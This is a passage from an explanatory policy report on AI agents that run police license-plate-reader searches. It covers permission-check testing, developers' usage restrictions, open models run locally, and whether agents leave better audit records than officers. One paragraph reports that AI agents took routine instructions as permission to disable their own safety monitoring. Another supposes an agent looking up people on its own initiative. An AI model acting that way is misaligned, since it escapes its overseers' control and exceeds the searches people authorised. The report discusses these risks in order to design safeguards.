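Tallam's tests used a simulated agent and simulated databases, so they show that the core calculations work but not that a whole police system would. The permission checks took about 5 to 15 microseconds each on average, so 66 of them would add about a thousandth of a second. A department couldn't reasonably reject the checks as too slow, though connecting them to real databases could add more delay. Tallam also doesn't resolve how organizations with different retention and access rules would keep a joint record, which is the main difficulty in a network of thousands of police agencies.

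### What AI developers can forbid

The developer of the underlying AI model can set its own limits through its terms of use. In early 2026, for example, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans, which led to a public dispute. A developer's ban could apply in every city, including those whose councils have never discussed AI search.

Such a ban would be hard to apply to plate readers. Ranking 3,000 drivers to find a few witnesses to a shooting might count as mass surveillance or as ordinary police work. The developer would also know little about the case behind a request, and a police supplier could switch to another model if it disliked the terms.

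Police could also avoid a developer's supervision by running an open model on their own computers. Stanley and Yu, who favor local software, cite analyses that put open models only about a year behind the best cloud models. Local software would keep the data from the developer, but the developer could no longer detect misuse or cut off a department. A city that relies on a developer's restrictions should write them into its own contract, so they still apply if the supplier changes models.

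### Whether an agent is easier to audit than an officer

An agent could leave a much better record than an officer does. An officer decides privately which of 60 cars looks interesting, while an agent has to make a tool call for each owner it looks up, and software can check every call before it runs. Many departments conducted only limited oversight of officers' searches, according to the review in The Philadelphia Inquirer. An agent has no personal reason to follow anyone, but an officer might ask it to follow a former partner. Testers could send it thousands of fake requests, including some like that, and count how many it refused.

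But officers would still tell the agent what to search for. The Albany investigator accused of searching for an ex-girlfriend's car about 3,000 times allegedly entered fake reasons, and could have given the same reasons to an agent. A limit on repeated lookups might have stopped most of those searches. For a single request, however, even a complete record of the agent's tool calls would not show why the officer asked.

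The record also has to be preserved, and somebody outside the department has to be able to read it. A supplier could shorten an agent's log, as Flock did with the search logs that other cities receive. The agent might also interfere with oversight. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A police agent should therefore be unable to change the software that logs and checks its calls.

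Responsibility is also harder to assign when an agent runs the searches. An officer who misuses a plate reader can lose a job or go to prison, and that threat presumably deters some others. But Virginia's criminal penalty covers only intentional misuse, and if an agent looks up 25 people on its own initiative, the detective using it may not have intended any particular lookup. A legislature could solve part of this problem by making the department responsible for every lookup its agents make, whether or not an officer asked for it.

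A flaw in an agent's ranking could also affect every department that uses it, while one officer's poor judgment affects that officer's own cases. The supplier could fix the flaw everywhere at once, but only after somebody noticed it. A reviewer would need to see both the 25 plates the agent selected and the 2,975 it didn't to notice that it regularly picks the wrong drivers.
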